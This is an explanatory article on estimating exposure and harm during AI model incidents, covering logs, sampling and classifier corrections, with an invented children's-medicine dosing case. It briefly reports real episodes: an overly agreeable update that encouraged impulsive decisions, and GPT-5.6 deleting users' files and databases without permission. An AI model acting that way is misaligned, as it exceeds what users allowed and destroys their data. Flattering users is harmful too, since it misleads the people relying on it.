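# Estimating who is harmed while an AI model incident is still under way

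## What has to be counted when an AI model causes harm

An AI model is a program, such as the language model behind a chatbot, that produces text, images or actions on request. A single model can serve many millions of people, so a fault in a new version may reach many of them before anyone notices it. The company responsible and the public authorities then have to estimate, from incomplete data, how many people the fault has hurt, who they are and how badly they have been hurt. Epidemiologists, drug regulators and the engineers who measure network outages have faced similar problems for much longer, and many of the available methods come from them.

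The estimate has to arrive within hours or days because four decisions depend on it: whether to withdraw the model, whom to warn, whether to notify the authorities and where to send help. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model after three days, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. The update had made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged impulsive decisions. A precise figure six months later may settle compensation, but it comes too late for the four decisions above.

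### From provider to third party

The *provider* is the company that trains the model or serves it to others, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. A *customer* is an organisation that builds the provider's model into its own product or work, such as a pharmacy chain that uses it for the help chat on its website. (EU law calls this organisation a deployer or a downstream provider, depending on its role.) The *end user* is the person who uses the model, such as a father who asks the pharmacy's chat how much fever syrup to give his daughter. The daughter, who takes the dose but has never used the model, is a *third party*. Many end users use the provider's own app instead of a customer's product.

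Each party holds a different piece of the evidence. The provider may have the text of the answer, the pharmacy may know the father's name, the father knows what he poured into the spoon, and a doctor may be the only person to connect the child's illness with the syrup. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single actor can see every sign of harm, because the signs are scattered among partner companies, cloud services and the developers who build on a model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares this with pesticides, which can injure both the people who handle them and consumers further down the line. Information about those injuries comes from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals, among others. The comparison fits the far end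 of the chain well but the maker's end less well, because a model provider often has a record of each conversation, while a pesticide maker has no record of each spraying.

### An invented incident

In an invented incident with invented figures, a provider releases an update, after which its model gives wrong doses of children's medicine in some answers. After 48 hours, the updated model is still live and has handled 10 million conversations. The provider is allowed to examine the content of the 6 million that took place in its own apps, but it does not keep the content of the other 4 million, which came through business customers. The *exposure window* is the time from when the fault went live until somebody stops it, or until now if it is still live. Here it is 48 hours so far.

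Disputes over medical advice from chatbots are already before the courts. A lawsuit described in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) accuses OpenAI of failing to safeguard users who seek health advice. In *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, Dupré (2026) reports that a family is suing the company over the death of a user who took epilepsy medication. Such cases have to establish whether the model caused the injury.

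### Incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has published definitions that many later frameworks adopt or adapt. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, call an event, a circumstance or a series of events an *AI incident* when "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

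- injury or harm to the health of a person or of groups of people;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is an event of the same sort that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Near misses therefore count as hazards. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss as harm to property. (Laws on reporting use narrower definitions of a *serious* incident.)

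In the invented case, the update is a hazard from the moment it goes live and becomes an incident when the first child is harmed. The provider may well not learn of that child for days, so it may still call the event "only a hazard" after it has become an incident.

Classifying an incident is also much easier than establishing causation. The OECD runs a public monitor that collects incidents from news reports and labels them. Its entry *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) is labeled an "incident" because the underlying article links the model to suicides and other harm. That explanation is AI-generated and relies on the press account of the lawsuits. Applying the label did not require anyone to measure how much of the harm would have occurred without the model.

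The definitions also don't establish how large an incident is. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items for an incident report, of which seven are mandatory, including severity and type of harm. The numbers of deaths, injuries and people involved are optional, so a report can be complete without them. Sidhu and colleagues also treat it as an open question whether harm from one model across many people and deployments counts as one incident or many. For decisions that have to be made within days, it is safer to count people than incidents.

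### Four counts

The word "affected" tends to cover several quite different groups of people in press reports and company statements. Four counts need separate names.

| Count | What it includes | In the invented incident |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | People who could have met the fault | Everyone who used the updated model or, on a stricter reading, everyone who asked it about a child's medicine |
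| Affected | People who did meet the fault | A father who received a wrong dose |
| Harmed | People who suffered a loss or injury as a result | His daughter, if he followed the answer and she fell ill |
| Attributable harm | Harm that would not have happened without the fault | Her illness, unless he would have misread the label and given the same wrong dose anyway |

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems in use, makes nearly the same distinctions. It separates the decisions a system influenced, the decisions a failure affected, the decisions in which harm followed, and the extra loss compared with a stated baseline. A safeguard, such as a father checking the answer against the bottle, can stop a failure before it hurts anyone. In the main set of *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI systems that act on a user's behalf, only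 81 of 336 records (24%) involve harm that actually occurred. That percentage mostly reflects which kinds of case people choose to disclose, so it cannot serve as a rate for any particular fault.

It is easy to confuse one count with another. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied this by roughly 800 million weekly users and reported 1.2 million, under a heading about how many people "are affected each week". These users had shown signs of distress, but the percentage doesn't measure whether the model answered them badly, so in the terms used here they were at most exposed. heise's *ChatGPT* misreported 0.15%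 of users as 0.15% of conversations, which gave 1.2 million conversations. That unit is wrong because one person may have dozens of conversations in a week.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, took the calculation further for the United States. They estimated that in 2025 users there had about 12 million chatbot conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and that in about 4 million of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They call the 4 million "harm", but by the definitions above these conversations were affected, and nobody knows how many of the people in them came to harm. They also found four individual, documented cases for that year in the OECD's monitor.

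Any of the three figures could support a headline about the same problem, yet the largest is three million times the smallest, and none is a good estimate of the number of people harmed. The four documented cases are a minimum, because collections based on press reports miss harm that stays private. The 4 million may be too high even as a count of affected conversations, because it depends on how often the models failed in "challenging" conversations, and OpenAI cautions that error rates on its deliberately hard tests do not represent ordinary traffic. A second public collection, the AI Incident Database, produced a range of 10,014 to 110,025 for the same year, but almost all of that came from two entries that describe whole populations of users or chatbots rather than single cases.

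People could make the same mistakes in describing the invented incident. "AI gives 10 million people wrong medicine advice" would be false, since 10 million is the number of conversations, not people, and most of those conversations presumably had nothing to do with medicine. A statement that mentioned only the confirmed illnesses would understate the harm.

### The basic identity

The counts are connected by simple arithmetic:

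**people harmed = people exposed × share of them who met the fault × share of those who came to harm**

This holds by definition, because the share who met the fault is affected divided by exposed and the share who came to harm is harmed divided by affected, so everything cancels except the number harmed. Any error must therefore come from the estimates that go into it. Srivastava gives a similar product for a single use of a system, multiplying the probability of a failure by the probability that the failure turns into harm and by the expected severity of that harm. He stresses that each term needs its own evidence. Tests of the model can support the failure rate, but they provide almost no evidence of what parents do with the answer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds (2026)* uses the same structure for deliberate misuse, with the number of attempts in place of exposure.

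The units must match throughout the calculation. In the invented incident, the provider has records of conversations, not a count of people, and one worried parent may have asked three times. A nurse who reaches the model through a customer's product may ask once and then treat several children. If the calculation starts from conversations, the last term has to be the number of people harmed per affected conversation, which can exceed one. The provider can start from all 10 million conversations or only those about children's medicine and reach the same answer, as long as it measures the fault rate over the same group. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation (2026)* shows why the denominator matters using automated driving, where a crash count is not an estimate of risk unless the amount of driving is also stated.

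Where groups differ, it is better to apply the identity to each and add the results. For the invented incident this gives

**people harmed = (6 million × f₁ × h₁) + (4 million × f₂ × h₂)**

where *f* is the share of conversations that met the fault and *h* is the number of people harmed per affected conversation. The provider can estimate f₁ by reading a sample from its own apps. It cannot do this for f₂, and it has no particular reason to assume that the two are equal: a pharmacy's customers ask about doses far more often than people who want help with an essay.

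Exposure is usually the first term known, because it comes from records the service already keeps. For example, in a notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, dated a fault from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 UTC on August 28, a window of 56.5 hours, but described the share affected only as "some requests". OpenAI (2026) similarly reported that a fault on February 10, 2026 lasted about 105 minutes and named the subscription plans involved. The share affected becomes known next, once somebody has examined a sample of conversations.

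The share of people who were harmed is usually the last figure to become known, and sometimes it is never known. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of incidents in which the developer can see the triggering event but not the harm, because the harm happens outside its systems. A child's illness, for example, would show up in hospital files or a lawsuit rather than in a chat log.

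Because of this order, measuring the fault rate more precisely may do little to narrow the estimate of the number harmed. Mengesha and colleagues express doubt as an uncertainty factor *u*, where the 95% range runs from the estimate divided by *u* to the estimate multiplied by *u*. Suppose that exposure is known exactly, that *u* is 2 for the share that met the fault and 10 for the share that came to harm, and that the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as that method assumes. The factor for the number harmed is then about 11. If the provider spent another day reading conversations and removed all doubt about the fault rate, the factor would fall only to 10.

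The identity also omits harm that doesn't pass through the fault, such as harm from a model that works as intended or from somebody's misuse of it. And it gives the number of people harmed, not the attributable harm, which requires a comparison with the *base rate*, or how often the same harm occurs without the incident. For example, parents gave wrong doses long before chatbots existed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens (2026)* borrows from disease surveillance the corresponding distinction between a steady background level and a surge above it.

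### What each decision needs

Not all four decisions require the finished estimate. Whether to withdraw the update depends mainly on the fault rate and on how bad a wrong dose could be, so the provider can decide as soon as a sample shows that the fault is real and not extremely rare, without waiting for a child to get sick.

Gomez and colleagues set out three conditions that together justify raising an alarm before anyone has confirmed harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the path to harm and the harm itself. They had graver events in mind, such as help with biological weapons, and modelled their approach on the international health rules that require notification of a single case of smallpox. The invented incident clearly meets the conditions on time and visibility, since the next dose may be hours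 away and the provider cannot see into the home. Whether it meets the condition on severity depends on which medicines are involved and how wrong the doses are, so those details are worth checking in the first hours. To decide whether to notify the authorities, the provider also has to consult the legal thresholds that apply to it.

To warn people, the provider needs their names or a way to reach them more than it needs a total. It can put a notice in its own apps knowing only the exposure count, but the notice would alarm many people who never asked about medicine. For the 4 million conversations that came through customers, it may have to ask those customers to pass the warning on.

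Sending help is the most demanding of the four. Poison centres and hospitals need to know roughly how many children may be ill, where they live and which medicine they took. To tell them this, the provider needs to know the share that came to harm, which is the term it is least able to observe.

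## What a provider's logs show and what they miss

Providers count exposure from their *telemetry*, the records a service automatically keeps of its own operation and use. Each time someone sends the model a message, called a *request*, the service writes a log entry, typically with the time, the account, the model version and the server that answered. A provider can keep this entry without the text of the message, and it is often enough to count exposure.

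OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) illustrates how much log entries can record. Users had complained that Codex, the company's coding assistant, was getting worse, so engineers compared requests by model, software build, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan to see which were associated with users leaving. Separate tests found slight problems on some older hardware. The log analysis gave some support to this finding, and OpenAI removed the machines.

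An exposure count uses the same fields. It goes from a window of time to the requests made in it, then to the accounts that sent them, and then to the people behind those accounts.

### When the window opens and closes

The exposure window opens when the faulty version answers its first request, and the release record should give that time. Providers often try a new version on a small group of users first, so counting the requests it answered is better than counting all traffic since the release date.

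The end of the window is easier to get wrong, because the first fix may not work. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records a disruption on June 16 that lasted 117 minutes. The company announced a fix at 18:00 UTC, but one model, Opus 4.8, kept failing about 10% of requests until 19:20. An estimate that ended the window at the announcement would have missed 80 of the 117 minutes. In July, a rollback restored OpenAI's services, but a second disruption followed a separate bug in the deployment system, as OpenAI later explained. Failed requests produce error messages, so both companies could see that the disruption had not ended. A wrong dose of medicine looks like any other answer in the logs, so the provider would have to test the model again to be sure the fix had worked.

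Faults can also overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes that made the company's coding assistant perform worse. They were live from March 4 to April 7, from March 26 to April 10 and from April 16 to April 20. These periods add up to 53 days, but the first two overlap by 12 days, so at least one change was live for a total of 41 days. Adding up the users exposed to each change would also count some people more than once. The April 10 fix came in a new version of the program, so anyone who kept running an old version may have been exposed for longer.

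The invented incident is still under way, so the count grows while people are working on it, and each figure needs a timestamp. Stopping the update won't end the danger immediately, because the father still has the answer on his phone and may go back to it before the next dose.

### Which requests to count

The provider then selects requests by model version, server and region. The version has to come from the provider's own records, because the name on the user's screen can be wrong. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) cites OpenAI documentation on a message limit for some ChatGPT subscribers. These subscribers got 160 messages with GPT-5.5 every three hours and a smaller model after that, while the screen still showed "GPT-5.5". A user's complaint about GPT-5.5 may therefore have been about the smaller model.

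Some faults occur only under particular conditions. One of the 2026 changes to Claude Code lowered the default amount of reasoning, which did not affect users who had chosen a higher setting. Another made the assistant lose its earlier reasoning, only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. According to Anthropic, an unrelated change to the display also suppressed this bug in most command-line sessions. To count exactly who was exposed, the provider would need log fields for the setting, the idle time and the display change. If a field is missing, the provider has to count a wider group as exposed.

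In the invented incident, the fault is in the model itself, so selecting by server or region doesn't narrow the group of 10 million conversations. Selecting by topic would narrow it a lot, but the provider can examine the text of only 6 million. For the other 4 million, it knows which customers sent the requests, and a pharmacy chain is more likely than a law firm to send questions about doses. Early on, selecting too many requests is safer than selecting too few, because if the engineers are wrong about the cause, a narrow selection leaves out people who need a warning.

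### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes how three bugs in the systems that run the Claude models made answers worse during August and September. It is unusual because it gives both the share of requests and the share of users affected.

| Bug | What went wrong | When it was live |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts | From August 5; fix deployed from September 4 |
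| Output corruption | Servers occasionally produced stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer, or obvious errors in code | August 25–28 for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; August 25–September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug | The system sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | From August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates); rolled back on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

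The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong type of server. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic also sells its models through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, where the same bug was much rarer. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, about one-ninetieth of the 16% above, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A provider that measured a fault in its own apps and applied the same rate to its cloud customers could be wrong by a similar factor. The rates would probably differ less for a fault in the model itself, such as the wrong doses. The affected period also differed, because the fix reached Anthropic's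 own platforms and Vertex AI by September 16 but was still rolling out on Bedrock when the company published its account. According to FAUN.dev, the Bedrock rollout finished on September 18.

Thirty days passed between the start of the routing error and the first deployment of the fix. Users complained from early August, but their reports looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. Its tests missed the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The three bugs also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random decline. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers did not immediately connect them with a routine traffic change made that day.

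Privacy protections slowed the work too. Anthropic's internal controls limit how and when engineers can read conversations, particularly those users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore could not examine the bad answers they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The company doesn't estimate how many days this added.

Late detection seems to be common for this kind of fault. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. That gap may have narrowed since, because the data are old and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. In 14.5% of the severe AI incidents studied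 in depth, the main symptom was a bad output from a system that had run without any error. A monitor that looks only for errors will miss bad outputs of this kind, such as a wrong dose.

### Why 0.8% of requests can become 30% of users

A user who sends many requests has many chances to meet a fault. If a share *p* of requests is faulty and each request carries the same independent risk, then somebody who sends *n* requests meets the fault at least once with probability

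**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If 0.8% of requests are affected, Anthropic's initial rate, and each request is affected independently, a user who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of at least one being affected, and a user who sends 300 has a 91% chance. People who work with a coding assistant all day can easily send that many.

However, the risks were not independent from one request to the next. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-ups. Suppose the 300 requests come in ten sessions of 30, and each session goes entirely to a right or a wrong server. The user then has ten chances of meeting the fault instead of 300, and the probability of meeting it at least once falls from 91% to about 8%.

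The average user gets 2.4 faulty answers in either case. About four in five users get between one and four of them if the risks are independent, whereas with sticky routing most users get none and 8% get about 31 each. This clustering is worse for the people affected, because they have little chance of noticing a disagreement between answers. It is also closer to what one would expect in the invented incident, where a parent asks several follow-up questions in one conversation and the model may repeat its mistake.

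To find the number of affected users, the provider has to count the accounts with at least one faulty request. This is straightforward if the log shows which requests were faulty, as it can for misrouting, because it records the server that handled each request. No log field shows that a response gave a wrong dose, so the provider first has to read a sample of conversations, and it should record which of them belong to the same account.

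Anthropic's percentages also have different denominators. The 16% is a share of requests to one model in one hour, and the 30% is a share of one product's users over several weeks. In its Codex investigation, OpenAI counted sessions instead, and put the share affected by a bug that made the assistant switch languages mid-sentence at less than 0.25%. That figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 30% without the number of sessions per user.

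Providers' notices from 2026 give outsiders less to work with. Anthropic's account of the Claude Code problems has exact dates but doesn't give the share of requests or users affected. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice from October, listed three affected components eight minutes after it opened but gave no scale. On the same page, OpenAI warns that its availability figures are averages across all models and subscription tiers, and that an individual customer's experience may differ. BTW Media makes a similar point about an OpenAI disruption with 18 affected components. A component is a reporting category, so nobody can convert 18 of them into a number of customers. An authority that wants a count during an incident will usually have to ask the provider for it.

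### From accounts to people

Accounts and people are connected by another identity:

**people = accounts × people per account ÷ accounts per person**

The number of people affected equals the number of accounts times the average number of people per account, divided by the average number of accounts per person. This holds because accounts × people per account and people × accounts per person both equal the number of pairs of a person and an account they use. As an invented example, suppose 900,000 accounts used a faulty model, with an average of 1.2 people per account and 1.1 accounts per person. That makes about 980,000 people. If families share accounts more than the provider thinks and the first average is really 1.5, there are about 1.23 million. A provider would probably have to get these averages from a survey, because its logs don't show which person is using an account.

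Counting accounts can understate or overstate the number of people. A couple who share a subscription look like one person. A nurse with a work account and a private one looks like two, and someone who uses a service without logging in may look like a new person on each visit. The undercounts and overcounts partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. For a shared account, the provider should count only the people who used it during the window.

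Many requests come from programs. Before it counts people, the provider should remove automated requests such as those from scripts that test the model every few minutes, but it should keep requests from programs that may pass answers on to people. If a clinic uses a script to draft leaflets for parents, a single automated request could reach hundreds of families.

None of this counts the children, who are third parties and have no accounts.

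### Where the logs stop

A provider's own records are incomplete or missing in five areas. The table shows what the provider can usually still see in each, though this varies with contracts and technical choices.

| Blind spot | What the provider cannot see | What usually remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with zero data retention | The text of questions and answers | The customer's account, the model version, and the number and times of requests |
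| Models resold through cloud platforms | The text, and often who the cloud company's customers are | Totals by model, if the cloud company shares them |
| A customer's own end users | Their names and often their number | The customer's account, and sometimes a code for each end user |
| Downloaded open-weight models | All use | Download counts and public complaints |
| Everything after the answer | What the person did and what happened next | Follow-up messages, feedback and complaints |

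*Zero data retention* is a contract term under which the provider, for legal or commercial reasons, does not store the content of a customer's requests. It hinders estimating the fault rate more than counting exposure. In the invented incident, the provider can still count the 4 million conversations it cannot read.

When a model is offered through a cloud platform, the provider may depend on another company even for the count. Anthropic published rates for both Bedrock and Vertex AI, so such figures can be obtained, but it did so weeks after the bug began. A provider that wants them within 48 hours would benefit from agreeing on the arrangements before an incident.

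A customer's end users are harder to count because all of them may appear in the log as one account. That account could belong to a single programmer or to a pharmacy chain with a million visitors. Some customers label each request with a code that stands for the end user without revealing a name. The provider can then count distinct codes, and the customer can later match them to people who need a warning. Without the codes, only the customer can count its end users.

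An *open-weight* model is one anyone can download and run on their own machines. Requests to those copies never reach the provider's logs. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one copy may sit unused while another serves a whole hospital. The provider can publish a corrected version but cannot withdraw the old copies, so it may never know when exposure to the faulty version ended.

Finally, even the full text of a conversation may not show whether a user lost data for good. In July 2026, developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the head of the Codex team said that the company had investigated "a handful of reports". That is a count of complaints, and the number of people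 who lost files could be much larger. According to the statement, the deletions "most commonly" occurred when users had given the model full access to their computer without the usual protections. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reported this as "almost always". The difference matters because an exposure count restricted to full-access sessions would miss the remaining cases. Even a complete list of sessions would not show which users had backups.

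Server logs may entirely miss faults in software that runs on the user's own machine. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a Codex bug that first shipped on October 1, 2025 and was still there when OpenAI published its investigation at the end of that month. The bug gave no obvious error messages and appeared only on computers with certain settings. Fitch, a Codex user, reported the cause on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the release.

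Harm can also appear in someone else's product. Fortune (2026) reported that, during the Claude Code problems of 2026, cybersecurity professionals warned of potentially dangerous declines in code quality. If faulty code reached working software, it would harm that software's users, most of whom would have no Anthropic account.

In the invented incident, the provider may learn of illnesses from parents who write back. A message such as "she has been sick since the syrup", in the same conversation as the wrong dose, would connect the model's answer with an illness. But a frightened parent is more likely to call a doctor than to return to the chat, so a lack of such messages is weak evidence that no child is ill.

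## Estimating the failure rate from a sample of conversations

After 48 hours, the provider in the invented incident knows that the updated model has handled 10 million conversations, but not how many of them contained a wrong dose. The share of conversations, outputs or users in which a problem occurs is its *prevalence*. Complaints from users usually arrive before anyone has estimated the prevalence, as do alerts from a *classifier*, a program that labels each conversation as containing the problem or not. Neither is enough on its own to calculate the prevalence.

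The number of complaints depends on how many people notice a fault and bother to report it. A parent who asks a model for a dose, for example, probably would not recognise a wrong answer and so would not report it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures harmful content, and finds that the prevalence of such content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

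The number of alerts depends on how good the classifier is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined language models that check the work of AI agents handling transactions, and found that they recognised only about a fifth of the fault patterns. If such a classifier flagged one output in ten, between 29% and 56% of all outputs might be faulty, though the paper offers this only as an order-of-magnitude illustration. In one case the classifier flagged nothing, which puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people also check some of the outputs.

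A random sample solves the first problem, because every conversation has the same known chance of selection, whether or not anybody complained about it. The share of wrong doses in the sample estimates the share in all the conversations, and the provider can calculate the error in that estimate. The error depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of conversations, so a sample of 20,000 can be enough for 6 million.

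The provider should sample conversations from the whole exposure window, since a fault can become more or less frequent from hour to hour, as Anthropic's routing error did. It should investigate conversations users complained about, but adding them to the sample would inflate the estimated rate. To estimate the number of affected users, it can choose accounts at random and check every conversation in each.

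Labellers also need a written definition of a wrong dose before they start. It should cover, for example, whether an answer counts as wrong if the dose is right for the age the parent gave but too high for the child's weight. Experts often disagree on such questions. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses to people in distress for OpenAI, they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. Pharmacists would probably agree more often about a dose, because they can look up the correct one.

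### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

In the invented incident, the provider samples 20,000 of the 6 million readable conversations, and its classifier flags 60 of them, or 0.3%. The classifier's *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it flags, is 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, is 99.9%.

Some flags are correct and others are false, so the flagged share has two parts:

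**flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

**flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)**

and solving for the true rate gives

**true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models used as classifiers. The correction fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, because the classifier then flags cases and non-cases at the same rate, so its flags contain no information.

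For the invented incident, the true rate is (0.003 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.002 / 0.799, or about 0.25%. That is about 15,000 wrong answers in 6 million conversations.

The standard error of the flagged share is √(0.003 × 0.997 / 20,000) = 0.039 percentage points. Dividing by 0.799 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of ±0.095 percentage points, so the 95% sampling range is roughly 9,300 to 20,700 wrong answers. The expected numbers behind the estimate are as follows.

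| In the invented sample | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No wrong dose | 20 | 19,930 | 19,950 |
| Total | 60 | 19,940 | 20,000 |

About 20 of the 60 flags are false, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand. This is because there are about 400 harmless conversations for every one with a wrong dose. For the same reason, a small change in specificity has a large effect on the estimate.

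| Specificity | False flags among the 60 | Estimated wrong answers in 6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 22,500 |
| 99.9% | 20 | 15,000 |
| 99.8% | 40 | 7,500 |
| 99.7% | 60 | 0 |

If specificity is below 99.7%, the formula gives a negative number, which means chance or a wrong input has distorted the result. Sensitivity matters much less here. The estimate would be about 17,200 at 70% sensitivity and about 13,300 at 90%.

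The range of 9,300 to 20,700 treats both error rates as known exactly, but the provider has to estimate them from conversations that people have already labelled. Lee and colleagues include this extra uncertainty. In their notation, the variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately

**[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²**

where *p* is the flagged share, *n* the sample size, *q₀* the specificity and *q₁* the sensitivity. People labelled *m₀* non-cases and *m₁* cases to test the classifier. When the true rate is low, θ² is tiny and (1 − θ)² is close to 1, so the number of labelled non-cases matters far more than the number of labelled cases.

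Suppose the provider tested its classifier on 2,000 harmless conversations and 200 wrong answers, and it flagged two of the harmless conversations and 160 of the wrong answers. The error rates are the same as before, but the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which adjusts for small counts, now runs from zero to about 26,000 wrong answers. Two false flags in 2,000 are compatible with a false-flag rate as high as 0.36%, which alone could explain all 60 flags.

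Having pharmacists read the 60 flagged conversations takes much less work. If they confirm 40, the provider no longer needs to know the specificity, and the estimate is 40 / (0.8 × 20,000), which is again 0.25%. The sampling range narrows slightly, to between 10,400 and 19,600.

This still leaves the sensitivity uncertain. Reading 1,000 unflagged conversations would probably turn up at most one missed case. The provider could instead ask the faulty model typical questions about doses, have pharmacists mark the answers, and count how many wrong answers the classifier catches. However, test questions may be easier to judge than worried parents' messages.

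A classifier's error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the share of true cases changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that this requires the classifier's errors to depend only on whether an answer is right, not on which model wrote it. He tested this with biology exam questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one no better than guessing, was 0.38 when the classifier judged answers from one model and 0.09 for another. In his simulations, applying one set of error rates to two models could make a comparison between them worse than no correction.

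A provider that tested its classifier on the previous version of the model should therefore test it again on the faulty one, especially if it wants to know whether wrong doses have become more common since the update.

### When the sample contains no cases

Some wrong doses are much more dangerous than others. Suppose that the provider also looks for tenfold overdoses and finds none in its 20,000 conversations. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the probability of finding no case in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce an empty sample at least 5% of the time satisfies

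**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−np), so *np* is about −ln 0.05, or 2.996. Rounding this to 3 gives the *rule of three*: if a sample of *n* contains no cases, the 95% upper limit for the rate is about 3/*n*.

For the invented incident, the limit is 3/20,000, or 0.015%, so up to 900 of the 6 million conversations could contain a tenfold overdose. That many such answers could kill children, even though the review found none in its sample of 20,000. The rule also assumes that the review would catch every case in the sample. With a sensitivity of 80%, the limit rises to about 1,100 conversations.

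Reducing the upper limit to 10 conversations would require a random sample of more than 1.5 million. For the rarest and worst outcomes, it makes more sense to search all the readable conversations for particular medicines and amounts, which some tools can do without showing the text to staff. The number of cases found is a minimum, because the search may miss others, while the random sample provides an upper limit.

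### Sampling risky conversations more often

Most conversations in a simple random sample are low-risk ones, such as requests for essays or recipes, and reviewing them adds little to the estimate. The provider can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of work by sampling risky conversations more often, as long as it corrects for this afterwards.

Suppose 300,000 of the 6 million readable conversations mention a child and a medicine. The provider draws 10,000 of these and 10,000 of the other 5.7 million. After careful checking, it finds 480 wrong doses in the first group and one in the second. The raw share is 481 in 20,000, or 2.4%. This is about ten times too high, because conversations that mention a child and a medicine make up half the sample but only 5% of all readable conversations.

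To remove the bias, the provider weights each conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. Each sampled conversation in the first group represents 30 conversations, and each in the second represents 570. The estimate is 480 × 30 + 1 × 570 = 14,970 wrong answers, almost the same as before. If the labels contain no errors, the 95% margin of error is about ±1,700, compared with about ±4,200 for a simple random sample of the same size.

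Reweighting does not remove the classifier's errors. With a specificity of 99.9%, the classifier would produce about ten false flags in the second group. Each would add 570 to the estimate, for a total of about 5,700. Pharmacists should therefore check the flags in that group first.

Pinterest uses the same principle every day to measure the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. In the version that Dobi and colleagues describe, an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. The score affects only selection and never serves as a label. A small added constant gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection.

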